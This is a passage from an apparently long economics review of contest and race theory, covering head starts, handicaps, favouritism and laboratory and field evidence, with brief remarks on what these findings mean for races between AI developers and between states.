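Laggards are much easier to discourage in a race, where the only prize goes to the first contestant to win a set number of rounds. Contestants gain the lead through play rather than receiving it from a designer. The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers laid the groundwork for models of such races. In their 1985 model, which leaves out luck, the laggard gives up once the lead is large enough, and the leader can then finish at its own pace. In their 1987 model, progress is uncertain. The leader works harder than the laggard, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

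A best-of-five race between two equally matched players shows all of this. Each round is a lottery contest, and the overall winner gets a prize worth 1.

| Score in rounds | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.175 each | | 0.349 |
| 1–0 | 0.119 | 0.027 | 0.146 |
| 2–0 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 1–1 | 0.164 each | | 0.328 |
| 2–1 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.188 |
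| 2–2 | 0.25 each | | 0.5 |

At 1–0, another win would bring the leader close to the prize, while a win for the laggard would only level the scores. The leader therefore has more than four times as much at stake as the laggard. At 2–0, the laggard has almost stopped trying, so the leader can try less hard too.

Klumpp and Polborn (2006) used a race with lottery rounds to model US presidential primaries, in which candidates compete state by state. In their model, candidates concentrate their effort in the early rounds. In the best-of-five race, the first round accounts for 55% of expected total effort, and whoever wins it goes on to win the race 90% of the time. This could explain why candidates who win in New Hampshire, one of the first states to vote, tend to win later primaries.

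Konrad and Kovenock (2009) modelled the rounds as all-pay auctions, which can make the concentration more extreme. In a best-of-three race between equals for a single prize worth 1, all the effort comes in round one. The loser of that round could at best force a deciding round, where the two contestants' combined effort would equal the value of the prize, leaving neither with an expected gain. The loser therefore gives up, and the leader wins round two without effort. This makes winning round one worth the full prize, so total effort in that round is 1.

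Konrad and Kovenock also showed that smaller prizes for individual rounds keep the laggard competing. If each round of this race carries a prize of 0.2, the laggard competes in round two and wins it one time in twelve, but 85% of the expected effort still comes in round one. A severe penalty for losing can have a stronger effect. Gelder (2014) found that, with such a penalty, a contestant who falls behind may work much harder than the leader.

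How much a lead discourages the laggard also depends on how long it is likely to last. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models a tug-of-war, in which a contestant wins by getting a set number of rounds ahead. Once the lead is large enough, the laggard nearly gives up, even if the finish is still many rounds away. If the prize instead goes to the first contestant to win a set number of rounds in a row, a single defeat wipes out a lead, and total effort approaches the full value of the prize as the required number grows. Effort also stays high in a tug-of-war that chance events can reset. Deng and colleagues reach the same result in a separate model of rivalry in a volatile environment, which they relate to competition over emerging technologies. None of these race models includes a shared risk, so they predict how hard contestants will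 work but not how safe the race will be.

### Announced and unannounced rewards

A reward for being ahead reduces effort only after the contestants know who will get it. Before that, it gives both of them a reason to hurry. A designer who wants less effort therefore has to consider what the contestants expect:

| Total effort over two rounds between equals | All-pay auctions, head start of 0.2 for the early winner | Lottery contests, early winner's effort counts three times |
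|---|---|---|
| No favouritism | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Favour announced before round one | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 | 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125 |
| Favour comes as a surprise after round one | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 |

In the lottery contests, the same favour raises total effort if the designer announces it and lowers total effort if contestants don't expect it. A surprise is hard to repeat, because contestants who have seen the designer reward a leader will compete to be the next leader. A government that announced favours for whichever AI developer was ahead would have the same problem, because developers would compete to be ahead.

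Contestants may also have their own reasons to put in their effort early. In *Repeated Contests with Commitment Types* (Barbieri and Serena, 2025), some contestants always fight as hard as they can, but their rivals cannot tell which ones. Rational contestants imitate them in the early rounds to intimidate later opponents.

A designer can avoid the early rush by choosing whom to favour on a basis that effort cannot affect. If the contestants know from the start who will get the advantage in round two, whatever happens in round one, then winning round one earns only that round's prize. Total effort is then 1.8 in the all-pay auctions and 0.875 in the lottery contests, the same as when the advantage comes as a surprise.

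## Do real contestants respond as the theory predicts?

Weaker contestants usually try harder when a rule gives them a better chance of winning, as the theory predicts. Stronger contestants are less predictable, but in most studies that track them separately, they don't relax much against a weak rival or work much harder when the contest becomes closer.

In some laboratory experiments, researchers know exactly how much effort participants make, because participants choose a number and pay for it in cash. In other studies, researchers see only performance, which also depends on skill, nerves and luck.

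### Small and large disadvantages

Schotter and Weigelt (1992), in *Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action*, ran the pioneering laboratory experiment. They charged some participants more than others for the same effort, then gave these disadvantaged participants a head start. The head start always benefited them. It also raised total effort significantly when the disadvantage was severe, since disadvantaged participants tended to drop out without it, but lowered total effort when the disadvantage was slight.

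This result contradicted Schotter and Weigelt's model. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Fain (2009) found a flaw in that model and offered a more complete one, a tournament in which costs rise with the square of effort. In Fain's model, increasing the weaker contestant's head start raises both contestants' efforts until it offsets the gap between them. Increasing it further lowers both contestants' efforts.

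The same head start can therefore help in one contest and hurt in another. Suppose the prize is worth 8, effort e costs the stronger contestant e², and the difference in luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

| Weaker contestant's cost | Total effort, no head start | Total effort, head start of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25e² (slight disadvantage) | 2.74 | 2.15 |
| 4e² (severe disadvantage) | 1.40 | 1.96 |

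A head start of 1 is far too big when the disadvantage is slight, because the contestants' efforts differ by only 0.3 before any head start, but it is close to the best size, 1.2, when the disadvantage is severe. Overly large head starts are one possible reason for Schotter and Weigelt's mixed result. The main weakness of their experiment is that choosing a number and paying for it is not much like work.

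### Schoolchildren solving puzzles

*The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament* (Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel, 2010; journal version 2013) used a real task and a disadvantage that already existed. The researchers recruited 336 children aged 10 to 13 from two similar private schools in Barcelona. One school taught sudoku in mathematics lessons and the other did not. Each child competed for 30 minutes against an unknown child from the other school, and whoever solved more small sudokus won a €7 book voucher.

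Some of the inexperienced children received a fixed bonus of 8 or 20 sudokus, which is a head start. Others received one extra sudoku for every one or two they solved, which has the same effect as a handicap on their rivals. On average, the bonuses levelled the contest by raising the inexperienced children's share of wins, across all possible pairings, from 23% to 51%.

Calsamiglia and colleagues found that the bonuses led inexperienced children to solve about four more sudokus, after adjusting for ability, school grades, age and sex. Without a bonus, these children averaged 23. Most experienced children also solved more when their rivals had a bonus, but the effect was smaller for abler children, and the very best solved slightly fewer. The winners' average performance fell by only 3%, or by 6% to 8% after adjusting for age.

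The type of bonus made almost no difference to the inexperienced children. The estimated gains were 4.7 sudokus for the large fixed bonus and 3.8 for the small one, compared with 3.6 for the large proportional bonus and 3.8 for the small one. In a lottery contest, a fixed bonus should replace a contestant's own effort, but children who started with 20 free sudokus did not reduce their effort.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The inexperienced children's raw average rose only from 22.9 to 24.0, and the larger gain appears only after the statistical adjustments. Each version of the contest had at most about 30 children from each school, and their abilities varied widely. Calsamiglia and colleagues also suggest that children new to sudoku may have been unable to judge how much a bonus was worth, which would explain why its type and size did not matter.

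### Inequality that does not reduce effort

Chowdhury and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which some kinds of inequality did not discourage contestants as expected:

- Hart and colleagues (2015) had the same people compete under equal and unequal conditions. Giving them unequal budgets reduced total effort, but giving them unequal prize values made no statistically significant difference.
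- March and Sahm (2017) found that weaker contestants reduced their effort when the prize was large, but found no significant change among stronger ones. They suggest that stronger contestants expect to win and work to avoid the disappointment of losing.
- Fallucchi and colleagues (2021) ran two-person lottery contests with unequal budgets, abilities or prize values, designed so that each should affect total effort in a similar way. Total effort was highest with unequal abilities, higher even than between equals. Stronger contestants behaved much the same throughout. Weaker ones worked harder than equals did when they had less ability, and less hard when they had a smaller budget or prize value.

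Hart and colleagues' result on prize values is only weak evidence against the theory, because the predicted effect can be small. In the running example of a lottery contest, the theory predicts only 11% less total effort than between equals with the same average value. Effort in the laboratory varies so much between people that an experiment can easily miss a difference this small.

Fallucchi and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because the weaker contestants responded in opposite directions to disadvantages that should have had similar effects. People may see low ability as something to make up for with hard work and a small prize as a reason not to bother, a distinction that standard contest models don't make.

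### Resentment of favoured rivals

Contest models usually end when someone wins the prize, but real rivals may still be able to hurt each other afterwards. In *Affirmative action and retaliation in experimental contests*, Fallucchi and Quercia (2018) studied this possibility by letting participants choose whether to enter a contest with a real task. Reserving part of the prize for disadvantaged participants brought more of them in without driving out the others, and total effort rose. But fewer people entered when participants could retaliate afterwards, which could undermine the policy's benefits.

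How people react to favouritism also depends on whether it seems justified. In *Perceived Fairness and Consequences of Affirmative Action Policies*, Schildberg-Hörisch, Trieu and Willrodt (2020) compared three quotas for low performers: one for people who had suffered discrimination, one for people who were less productive, and one for people who had chosen to work for a shorter time. Participants were more willing to compete under the quotas they thought fairer, and retaliated less against the winners. None of the quotas reduced overall efficiency.

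By contrast, Petters and Schröder (2018) found in *Justification as a Key Determinant of the Success of Affirmative Action* that quotas lowered the performance of the people they favoured. When those people had not faced discrimination, quotas also led participants to sabotage each other more and help each other less. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a similar finding by Balafoutas and colleagues (2016) that people whom a quota favoured at random performed worse, while their rivals performed better.

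Quotas differ from head starts, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But head starts may well cause resentment too, because experienced children in Barcelona thought large bonuses less fair than small ones, and fixed bonuses less fair than proportional ones.

### Golf and horse racing

Sport offers skilled contestants and larger prizes, but the effect of a rule is harder to isolate. Franke (2012) studied amateur golf tournaments and found that players performed better under handicap rules. This supports levelling, but an average improvement does not show whether the better or the weaker golfers responded.

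Brown and Chowdhury (2017) studied handicap weights in horse racing. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, putting more weight on the favourites made other horses more likely to win. This shows that the handicap levels the race, but it provides little evidence about effort, because a horse carrying more weight will be slower even if horse and jockey try just as hard.

Brown (2011) found that other professional golfers did worse when Tiger Woods played in a tournament than when he unexpectedly missed it. Woods was usually the strongest player in the field, so this is some evidence of how weaker players respond to a favourite, but it doesn't show how the favourite responds to them.

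### Darts

Researchers can observe both responses in darts, because players throw in turn and cannot interfere with each other. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, analysed 4,776 professional matches from 2010 to 2020 among more than 400 players. They measured performance as a player's average score per three darts over the first nine darts of each game, when players are mainly trying to score as many points as possible. To measure inequality, they divided the favourite's average over the previous two years by the underdog's. Because the tournament draw is partly random, the same player faces opponents of very different strength.

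When this ratio was one standard deviation (about 0.05) higher, the underdog's average fell by about 0.75 points and the favourite's rose by about 0.25. For comparison, the favourite typically outscores the underdog by about 5 points. The favourites' improvement came in the first half of the match and mainly among the highest-ranked players.

The two sides responded in opposite ways, as Drugov and Ryvkin found they do in most contest models when inequality is small. Brox and Goller consider the favourites' response contrary to theory because the usual prediction is that both sides ease off.

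Favourites may also have done better in unequal matches for psychological reasons. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke under the pressure of a close match, or try harder against a much weaker opponent because losing would be embarrassing. If choking is the reason, favourites tried no less hard in close matches but threw less accurately.

Darts also has a built-in head start, because the player who throws first in a game never has fewer darts than the opponent and sometimes has more. When the underdog started the match, the underdog's average rose by 0.69 points and the favourite's chance of winning fell by 7.5 percentage points. The favourite's average fell by 0.23 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

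The head start seemed to matter more in unequal matches, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The head start raised the underdog's average by 0.84 points in the most unequal third of matches, by 0.79 in the middle third and by 0.45 in the most even third. The difference between the highest and lowest estimates is well within the margin of error.

A more serious weakness is that the head start is not assigned at random. Before the match, each player throws one dart at the centre of the board, and whoever lands closer starts. Brox and Goller adjust for the players' ability, ranking and experience, but they cannot fully adjust for form on the day. An underdog who wins this throw may be throwing unusually well, or the favourite unusually badly. Either would make the head start look more effective than it is.

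### Studying for a mathematics contest

Cotton, Hickman and Price (2016), in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, ran a field experiment that measured preparation as well as performance. They recruited 992 pupils from ten schools in Utah, who took a practice mathematics test and sat the real one about two weeks later. Between the tests, pupils could work on practice problems on a website that recorded how long they spent there. The top 30% won between $4 and $34.

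The younger pupils were at a disadvantage because they had studied mathematics for one year less. Half of the pupils competed against their own year and the year above or below. For the other half, each year group had its own fair share of the prizes, so seventh-graders competed only against other seventh-graders. Like a head start, this quota improves the weaker group's chances.

With reserved prizes, younger pupils spent 181% more time on the website and scored 0.62 points higher on the 25-question test, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Cotton and colleagues found no significant change in the older pupils' average study time or final scores.

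The theory also predicted that the most able younger pupils would work less hard, because they no longer had to beat older pupils, and that those in the middle would work harder, because they now had a chance. Among seventh-graders, scores in the middle half of the range rose by 17% to 43% of a standard deviation, and scores near the very top fell. The older pupils showed the opposite pattern, but it was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

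The increase in study time was small in absolute terms. Only 118 of the 992 pupils used the website, so the average for younger pupils rose from about 3 minutes to 8.5 minutes over the whole study period. Some of the gain in scores may have come from pupils trying harder during the test. About 10% of pupils missed the final test, and younger pupils were more likely to miss it if they had no reserved prizes. Cotton and colleagues think these absences led them to underestimate the benefit of reserved prizes, because among the absent pupils, those with reserved prizes had done better on the practice test.

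Studies of university admissions, where much more is at stake, have found less benefit. Estevan and colleagues (2019) studied a Brazilian public university that added 30 points to the admission scores of applicants from public high schools, plus 10 for those from disadvantaged backgrounds. The researchers expected these applicants to perform better and private-school applicants to perform worse. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the bonus got more public-school applicants admitted but did not significantly improve their test performance, while private-school applicants did marginally better. Cotton and colleagues report that Ferman and Assunção (2011) found evidence that black pupils' test scores in Rio de Janeiro fell after elite universities introduced a quota.

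### Leaders and laggards during a contest

The evidence on contestants who fall behind during a contest mostly agrees with the race models. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a laboratory test of the best-of-three lottery contest by Mago and colleagues (2013). Contestants' efforts diverged after the first round mainly because the leader had more to gain from winning the next round. There was no sign that an early win boosted effort through confidence alone.

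Smaller prizes along the way also seem to keep laggards trying, as Konrad and Kovenock's model predicts. Iqbal and Krumer (2019) studied the Davis Cup, in which two national tennis teams play up to five matches. Before 2009, the favourite in the fourth match was more likely to win when their team was ahead than when it was behind. After the organisers began awarding individual ranking points for every win, this difference was no longer statistically significant.

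One study comes closer to competition between businesses. Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez (2009) analysed sales contests that a commodities company ran among its retailers. Retailers in the lead significantly reduced their sales effort. Those behind worked harder, unless they were so far behind that they gave up. However, the retailers were selling for the same company and were not trying to drive each other out of the market.

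### Who responds more, the favourite or the underdog?

In most of these studies, the weaker contestants respond more:

| Study and change | Prediction | Weaker contestants | Stronger contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brox and Goller: wider gap in ability | Both ease off, in the usual story | Down 0.75 points | Up 0.25 points |
| Brox and Goller: underdog starts | Depends on the model | Up 0.69 points | No detectable change |
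| Calsamiglia and colleagues: bonus sudokus | Both work harder if the bonus levels the contest | Up about 4 sudokus | Up for most, slightly down for the best |
| Cotton and colleagues: reserved prizes | Weaker work harder on average, stronger unclear | Up 0.62 points | No detectable change |
| Estevan and colleagues: bonus points for admission | Weaker do better, stronger do worse | No significant change | Marginally better |

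None of the main models matches how darts players responded to the head start. A head start should make the stronger contestant try harder in an all-pay auction and both contestants try harder in Fain's tournament, while a small one should not increase effort in a lottery contest. In darts, only the underdog improved, and the margin of error rules out an equally large improvement by the favourite.

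Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech tested favouritism more directly in a laboratory all-pay auction, using bid caps and tie-breaking rules. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the best combination of the two encouraged weaker bidders even more than the theory predicted. But according to Brox and Goller, stronger bidders became less aggressive, which offset the benefit. This matters because head starts in all-pay auctions rely on stronger contestants to supply the extra effort.

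A designer who wants to lower effort by widening the gap between contestants also needs the stronger one to relax. The retailers did relax, but the darts players did not, and stronger contestants in the laboratory often did not change their effort. The evidence that a wider gap discourages the weaker side is much firmer.

### What overspending does to laboratory results

Participants in laboratory contests often put in more effort than the equilibrium predicts. One likely reason is that people enjoy winning for its own sake. Cotton and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which simply describing a task as a contest led some participants to perform better.

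Enjoyment of winning can hide the discouragement effect when contestants have unequal prize values. Suppose two people compete in a lottery contest for prizes worth 2 and 1, and each also gets enjoyment worth 1 from winning. They then behave as if their values were 3 and 2, which are less unequal in proportion. Their total effort is 1.2, compared with 1.25 if both had values of 2.5, so inequality lowers effort by 4%. Without the enjoyment of winning, it would lower effort by 11%. In an all-pay auction, the same enjoyment would reduce how often the weaker contestant stays out from half the time to a third.

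Enjoyment of winning does not hide the effect of unequal ability. If two contestants value the prize equally but one's effort counts double, total effort is 11% lower than between equals, however much they enjoy winning. So overspending could help explain why Hart and colleagues found no significant effect of unequal prize values, but it does not explain why effort rose with unequal abilities in Fallucchi and colleagues' experiment.

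Baik and colleagues (2020), whom Chowdhury and colleagues cite, found that total effort in contests between equals varied with the size of the budgets participants were given. In the standard models, money that a contestant would never spend makes no difference. How much participants spend in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how much they would spend elsewhere. Comparisons between two versions of an experiment are more reliable, as long as both versions encourage the same overspending.

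### From individuals to firms and states

These findings come mostly from individuals who compete for minutes or days, often for small prizes. Professional darts players have much more at stake, but they have already practised for years, and a match measures only how well they perform that day. A company in a technology race, by contrast, decides how many people to hire and how much equipment to buy, and can move its money elsewhere if it expects to lose.

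Some of the psychology should matter less in firms. A board is less likely than a darts player to choke under pressure, and investors may not let a firm overspend just for the pleasure of winning. If so, firms may give up more readily than laboratory subjects, and the standard models may describe them better. But managers may also care about winning for its own sake, and the retailers' behaviour suggests that businesses work harder when they are only slightly behind.

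Drawing conclusions about states is harder still. A pupil who stops studying loses the chance of a $34 prize, but a government may believe that falling behind would put the country's survival at risk. In Gelder's model, such a severe penalty for losing can make the laggard work harder than the leader. States can also retaliate in far more ways than the participants in Fallucchi and Quercia's experiment could. A government therefore cannot rely on experiments with vouchers and small cash prizes to predict that a rival state will give up once it is far enough behind.

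## When does widening a gap reduce total effort?

Raising the laggard's costs or giving the leader a head start widens the gap between two contestants and usually reduces total effort. Lowering the leader's costs also widens the gap but can raise total effort, even if the leader ends up with the same chance of winning as under the other two methods. A designer who wants less effort therefore has to choose how to widen the gap as well as how far.

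### Tullock's ways of limiting waste

Economists have long studied such a designer in work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture existing wealth, for example by lobbying for a monopoly licence. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, explain that society wants as little effort as possible in these contests because it is unproductive. The official who awards the licence may want as much as possible, since some of the effort is bribes.

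In his 1980 paper on the lottery contest, Gordon Tullock was partly looking for ways to limit this waste. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026), he suggested reducing the number of contestants, making costs rise more steeply with effort, or biasing the contest towards a chosen winner, and acknowledged that each had drawbacks.

How much total effort falls when there are fewer contestants depends on how decisive the contest is, meaning how reliably the highest effort wins. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs 1. In a lottery contest, n identical contestants make a total effort of (n − 1)/n, so cutting their number from ten to two lowers total effort from 0.9 to 0.5. In an all-pay auction, the same cut leaves average total effort unchanged, because it is 1 for any group of two or more identical contestants.

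Steeper costs also reduce total spending in a lottery contest. If effort e costs e² instead of e, two equal contestants competing for a prize worth 1 spend a total of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Biasing a contest towards a chosen winner reduces total effort in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction. If the designer counts one of two equal contestants' effort w times, total effort is 2w/(1 + w)² in the lottery contest and 1/w in the all-pay auction. A weight of 9 lowers total effort from 0.5 to 0.18 in the lottery contest and from 1 to 0.11 in the all-pay auction. A small bias has little effect in the lottery contest, where a weight of 1.1 lowers total effort by only 0.2%, compared with 9% in the all-pay auction.

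A strong bias largely settles the outcome in advance. With a weight of 9, the chosen contestant wins 90% of the time in the lottery contest and 94% in the all-pay auction. A designer who accepts those odds could instead award the prize directly. Mealem and Nitzan cite a model by Epstein and colleagues (2011) in which a designer who cares enough about the contestants' welfare gives the prize to the one who values it more. Bias is more useful to a designer who can influence a contest but can't cancel it.

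### Suppressive and empowering contests

Holding back the laggard lowers total effort most if the leader then reduces its own effort. Whether the leader does so depends on a property of the contest that Sorokin and Matros call suppression or empowerment.

When the contestant making more effort adds a little more, the other's next unit of effort becomes less effective in a suppressive contest and more effective in an empowering one. Sorokin and Matros give the example of two firms competing for a patent. If patent protection is strong, further research by the firm that is investing more closes off opportunities for its rival, so the contest is suppressive. If knowledge leaks out easily, the same research gives the rival more to build on, so the contest is empowering. Cycling is empowering too, because the rider in front shelters the rider behind from the wind.

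Lottery contests are always suppressive. If the first contestant's effort is 2 and the second's is 1, extra effort raises the second's chance of winning at a rate of 0.222 per unit. If the first's effort rises to 3, that rate falls to 0.188. The same property makes the first contestant reduce effort when the second does. If the second's effort drops from 1 to 0.5 while the first's stays at 2, the rate at which extra effort raises the first's chance of winning falls from 0.111 to 0.08.

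To study both cases, Sorokin and Matros use a different rule for the chance of winning. If a contestant makes an effort of x and its rival makes an effort of y, the first wins with probability:

½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy)

The formula applies as long as the result is between 0 and 1. The number c sets how much effort matters near zero, and b sets how quickly returns to effort diminish. The contest is suppressive if a is positive and empowering if a is negative.

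Sorokin and Matros solve the model for contestants with equal costs, but the same formula also gives the equilibrium when costs differ. Let b and c be 1:

| Unit costs (leader, laggard) | Efforts in a suppressive contest (a = 1) | Total | Efforts in an empowering contest (a = −2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.293 and 0.293 | 0.586 | 0.207 and 0.207 | 0.414 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.276 and 0.120 | 0.396 | 0.213 and 0.120 | 0.333 |
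| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.463 and 0.266 | 0.729 | 0.295 and 0.212 | 0.507 |

When the laggard's cost rises to 0.75, the leader works less in the suppressive contest but slightly harder in the empowering one. Total effort falls in both because the laggard cuts back so much. When the leader's cost falls to 0.25, total effort rises in both, and in the empowering contest even the laggard works a little harder.

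A designer might also lower effort by changing the contest while keeping the contestants equal. With both costs at 0.5, total effort peaks at 1 when a is 2 and falls on either side. It is 0.5 when a is 4, where suppression is so strong that the contestants have to randomise. In one equilibrium, each makes no effort half the time and an effort of 0.5 otherwise. Sorokin and Matros regard this unpredictability as a drawback of strong suppression. Making the contest empowering avoids it. They suggest that antitrust enforcement and patent rules that let knowledge spread make a contest more empowering, because falling behind matters less when the leader makes it easier to catch up.

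That suggestion reduces effort by making a lead less secure, which conflicts with the idea of widening a gap. The model is also limited as evidence about races. It has a single round, so "ahead" means only making more effort at that moment. It also represents everything about patents, hiring and investors with one number, a, which nobody has measured for a real technology race.

Learning one's own cost also has opposite effects in the two kinds of contest. Suppose each contestant's unit cost is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. If the contestants know only the average, total effort is the same as in the first row of the table. If each learns its own cost but not its rival's, total effort falls from 0.586 to 0.545 in the suppressive contest and rises from 0.414 to 0.425 in the empowering one. A designer who wants less effort should therefore help contestants learn their own costs only if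 the contest is suppressive.

### Raising the laggard's cost or lowering the leader's

Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 1, with unit costs of c₁ for the leader and c₂ for the laggard. Since a unit cost of c has the same effect on effort as a prize value of 1/c, the standard equilibria give these formulas:

| | Lottery contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1/(c₁ + c₂) | 1/(2c₂) + c₁/(2c₂²) |
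| Total spending | 2c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² | c₁/c₂ |

Total spending depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Starting from equal costs of 1, doubling the laggard's cost and halving the leader's therefore have the same effect on spending. They also have the same effect on who wins. The leader's chance rises from 50% to 67% in the lottery contest and to 75% in the all-pay auction. But they have different effects on effort:

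| Unit costs (leader, laggard) | Efforts, lottery contest | Total effort | Total spending | Expected efforts, all-pay auction | Total effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.222 and 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.444 and 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

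In the lottery contest, doubling the laggard's cost cuts total effort by a third, and halving the leader's cost raises it by a third. In the second case, the leader spends less but makes 78% more effort, because each unit costs half as much.

Either change helps a designer who wants to reduce wasted money, as in rent-seeking. Only the change to the laggard's cost helps one who wants to slow the contestants down, because a subsidised leader works faster even though it spends less.

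In the all-pay auction, both changes lower total effort, but halving the leader's cost leaves the leader's effort at 0.5. The leader's average effort is always half the most that the laggard is willing to exert, whatever the leader's cost. All of the reduction therefore comes from the laggard, and total effort would stay above 0.5 even if the leader's cost fell almost to zero. Raising the laggard's cost can push total effort toward zero. At a cost of 4, for example, total effort is 0.156.

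Lowering the leader's cost reduces total effort only when the contest is highly decisive. Even in a Tullock contest with r = 1.3, which is more decisive than a lottery contest, halving the leader's cost raises total effort from 0.65 to 0.80. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues (2012), cited by Fu and Wu, find that an administrator who wants the best performance may give more productive resources to the stronger of two firms.

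Raising the laggard's cost can also fail to reduce total effort if there is another rival. With three equal contestants whose unit costs are 1, total effort is 0.667 in the lottery contest and 1 in the all-pay auction. Doubling one contestant's cost drives it out of both contests. Total effort then falls to 0.5 in the lottery contest but stays at 1 in the all-pay auction, because the other two make up the difference. The designer would have to hold back every close rival to slow the leader down.

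### When a bias makes contestants work harder

Even a bias that doesn't change contestants' costs can sometimes raise total effort. In earlier examples from Drugov and Ryvkin, either the gain was small or the designer could not tell the contestants apart, but the gain can be large between two equal contestants.

In one version of their tournament, effort e costs ⅔e^1.5, the prize is worth 1, and the difference in luck is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Without bias, each contestant's effort is 0.25. If the designer multiplies one contestant's effort by 1.5 and the other's by 0.5, the favoured contestant's effort rises to 0.5625 and the other's falls to 0.0625. Total effort rises by a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.625, although the favoured contestant now wins 91% of the time.

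As before, this depends on each further unit of effort being harder than the last, but by a shrinking amount. It also depends on how luck affects the outcome. Here, each extra unit of score raises the chance of winning by the same amount, however far ahead the contestant is, so the favoured contestant has no reason to relax. In a lottery contest, an extra unit helps less as the lead grows. A designer who wants to use bias to lower effort therefore needs to know both how the difficulty of further effort rises and whether a large lead makes that effort less useful.

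### Granting the leader a head start

A head start gives the leader an advantage without lowering its cost of effort. Suppose two equal contestants, each with a unit cost of effort of 1, compete for a prize worth 1, and the designer gives one a head start of h.

Konrad (2002), in *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights*, worked out the equilibrium of an all-pay auction in which one side has a head start, a more effective use of effort, or both. With only a head start, the leader makes no effort with probability h and otherwise chooses an effort at random between 0 and 1 − h. The laggard also makes no effort with probability h, but otherwise chooses at random between h and 1, since any effort below h would be wasted. The averages are:

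- leader's expected effort = (1 − h)²/2
- laggard's expected effort = (1 − h²)/2
- total effort = 1 − h

In a lottery contest, a head start h replaces the leader's own effort, as Franke and colleagues observed, so the laggard does not reduce effort until h reaches 0.25. Beyond that point, the leader makes no effort and the laggard's best response is √h − h.

| Head start | Leader and laggard, all-pay auction | Total effort | Leader and laggard, lottery contest | Total effort |
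|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 and 0.495 | 0.9 | 0.15 and 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.281 and 0.469 | 0.75 | 0 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 0.75 | 0.031 and 0.219 | 0.25 | 0 and 0.116 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In both contests, most of the early reduction in effort comes from the leader. In the all-pay auction, a head start of 0.25 cuts the leader's effort by 44% and the laggard's by 6%. In the lottery contest, it cuts the leader's effort by 100% and leaves the laggard's unchanged. Doubling the laggard's cost of effort in the lottery contest has the reverse effect, cutting the laggard's effort by 56% and the leader's by 11%. If the designer is mainly worried about a reckless laggard, a modest head start for the leader will not help much.

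In the all-pay auction, a head start also makes the laggard compete less often but harder when it does, which its overall average effort doesn't show. Without the head start, the laggard always competes, and its effort averages 0.5. When it has to overcome a head start of 0.5, it stays out half the time, but its effort averages 0.75 when it competes.

A small head start also does little to raise the leader's chance of winning. In the lottery contest, that chance stays at 50% for head starts of up to 0.25. With a head start of 0.5, the leader wins 71% of the time in the lottery contest and 62.5% in the all-pay auction.

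If the contestants are already unequal, it takes an even larger head start to change the laggard's effort in a lottery contest. In the running example, with values of 2 and 1, a head start for the stronger contestant doesn't change the weaker one's effort until it exceeds 0.444, the stronger one's effort without a head start. In the all-pay auction, a head start of 0.5 for the stronger contestant lowers total effort from 0.75 to 0.3125. In both contests, a head start of 1 ends the competition, because the prize is worth only 1 to the weaker contestant.

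A designer who combines the head start with a handicap on the laggard can use less of each. Konrad's equilibrium implies that if each unit of the laggard's effort counts as b units, with b no greater than 1, total effort in the all-pay auction between equals is b − h. Counting the laggard's effort at half weight lowers total effort to 0.5, and adding a head start of 0.25 lowers it to 0.25. Raising the head start to 0.5 ends the contest. This combination also ends a lottery contest, because the most effort the laggard would consider is worth only 0.5 in score.

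### A lead has to keep up with the prize

A head start deters the laggard completely only if it is at least as large as the prize. In an all-pay auction where the prize is worth B to both contestants and the head start is h, total effort is B − h when B is larger than h. With a head start of 1, neither contestant makes any effort for a prize of 1. If the prize then grows to 2, total effort rises to 1, the same as two equal contestants would have made for the original prize.

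In Konrad's model, a leader can affect the size of the prize. A ruler decides how much to invest in a country, and a rival then sees the result and may try to seize power. Suppose an investment of k makes the country worth 2√k to whoever rules it next. A ruler with no rivals would invest 1, making the country worth 2. With a rival and a head start of 1, the ruler's expected payoff from any country worth more than 1 is only 1, because the fight for power uses up the rest. The ruler therefore invests only 0.25, which makes the country worth exactly 1 and keeps the rival away.

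Better investment opportunities can make this worse. If investment becomes twice as productive, so that the country is worth 4√k, the ruler cuts investment to 0.0625 to keep the country's value at 1. A ruler whose effort is also more effective than the rival's keeps part of any increase in that value, so may prefer to invest more and accept the fight.

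## Do models of technology races find that a larger lead is safer?

A larger lead is safer in some models of technology races and more dangerous in others. It can let the leader take more care, but it can also make the laggard reckless or give the leader an advantage that it won't risk by slowing down.

### Why less effort can mean more danger

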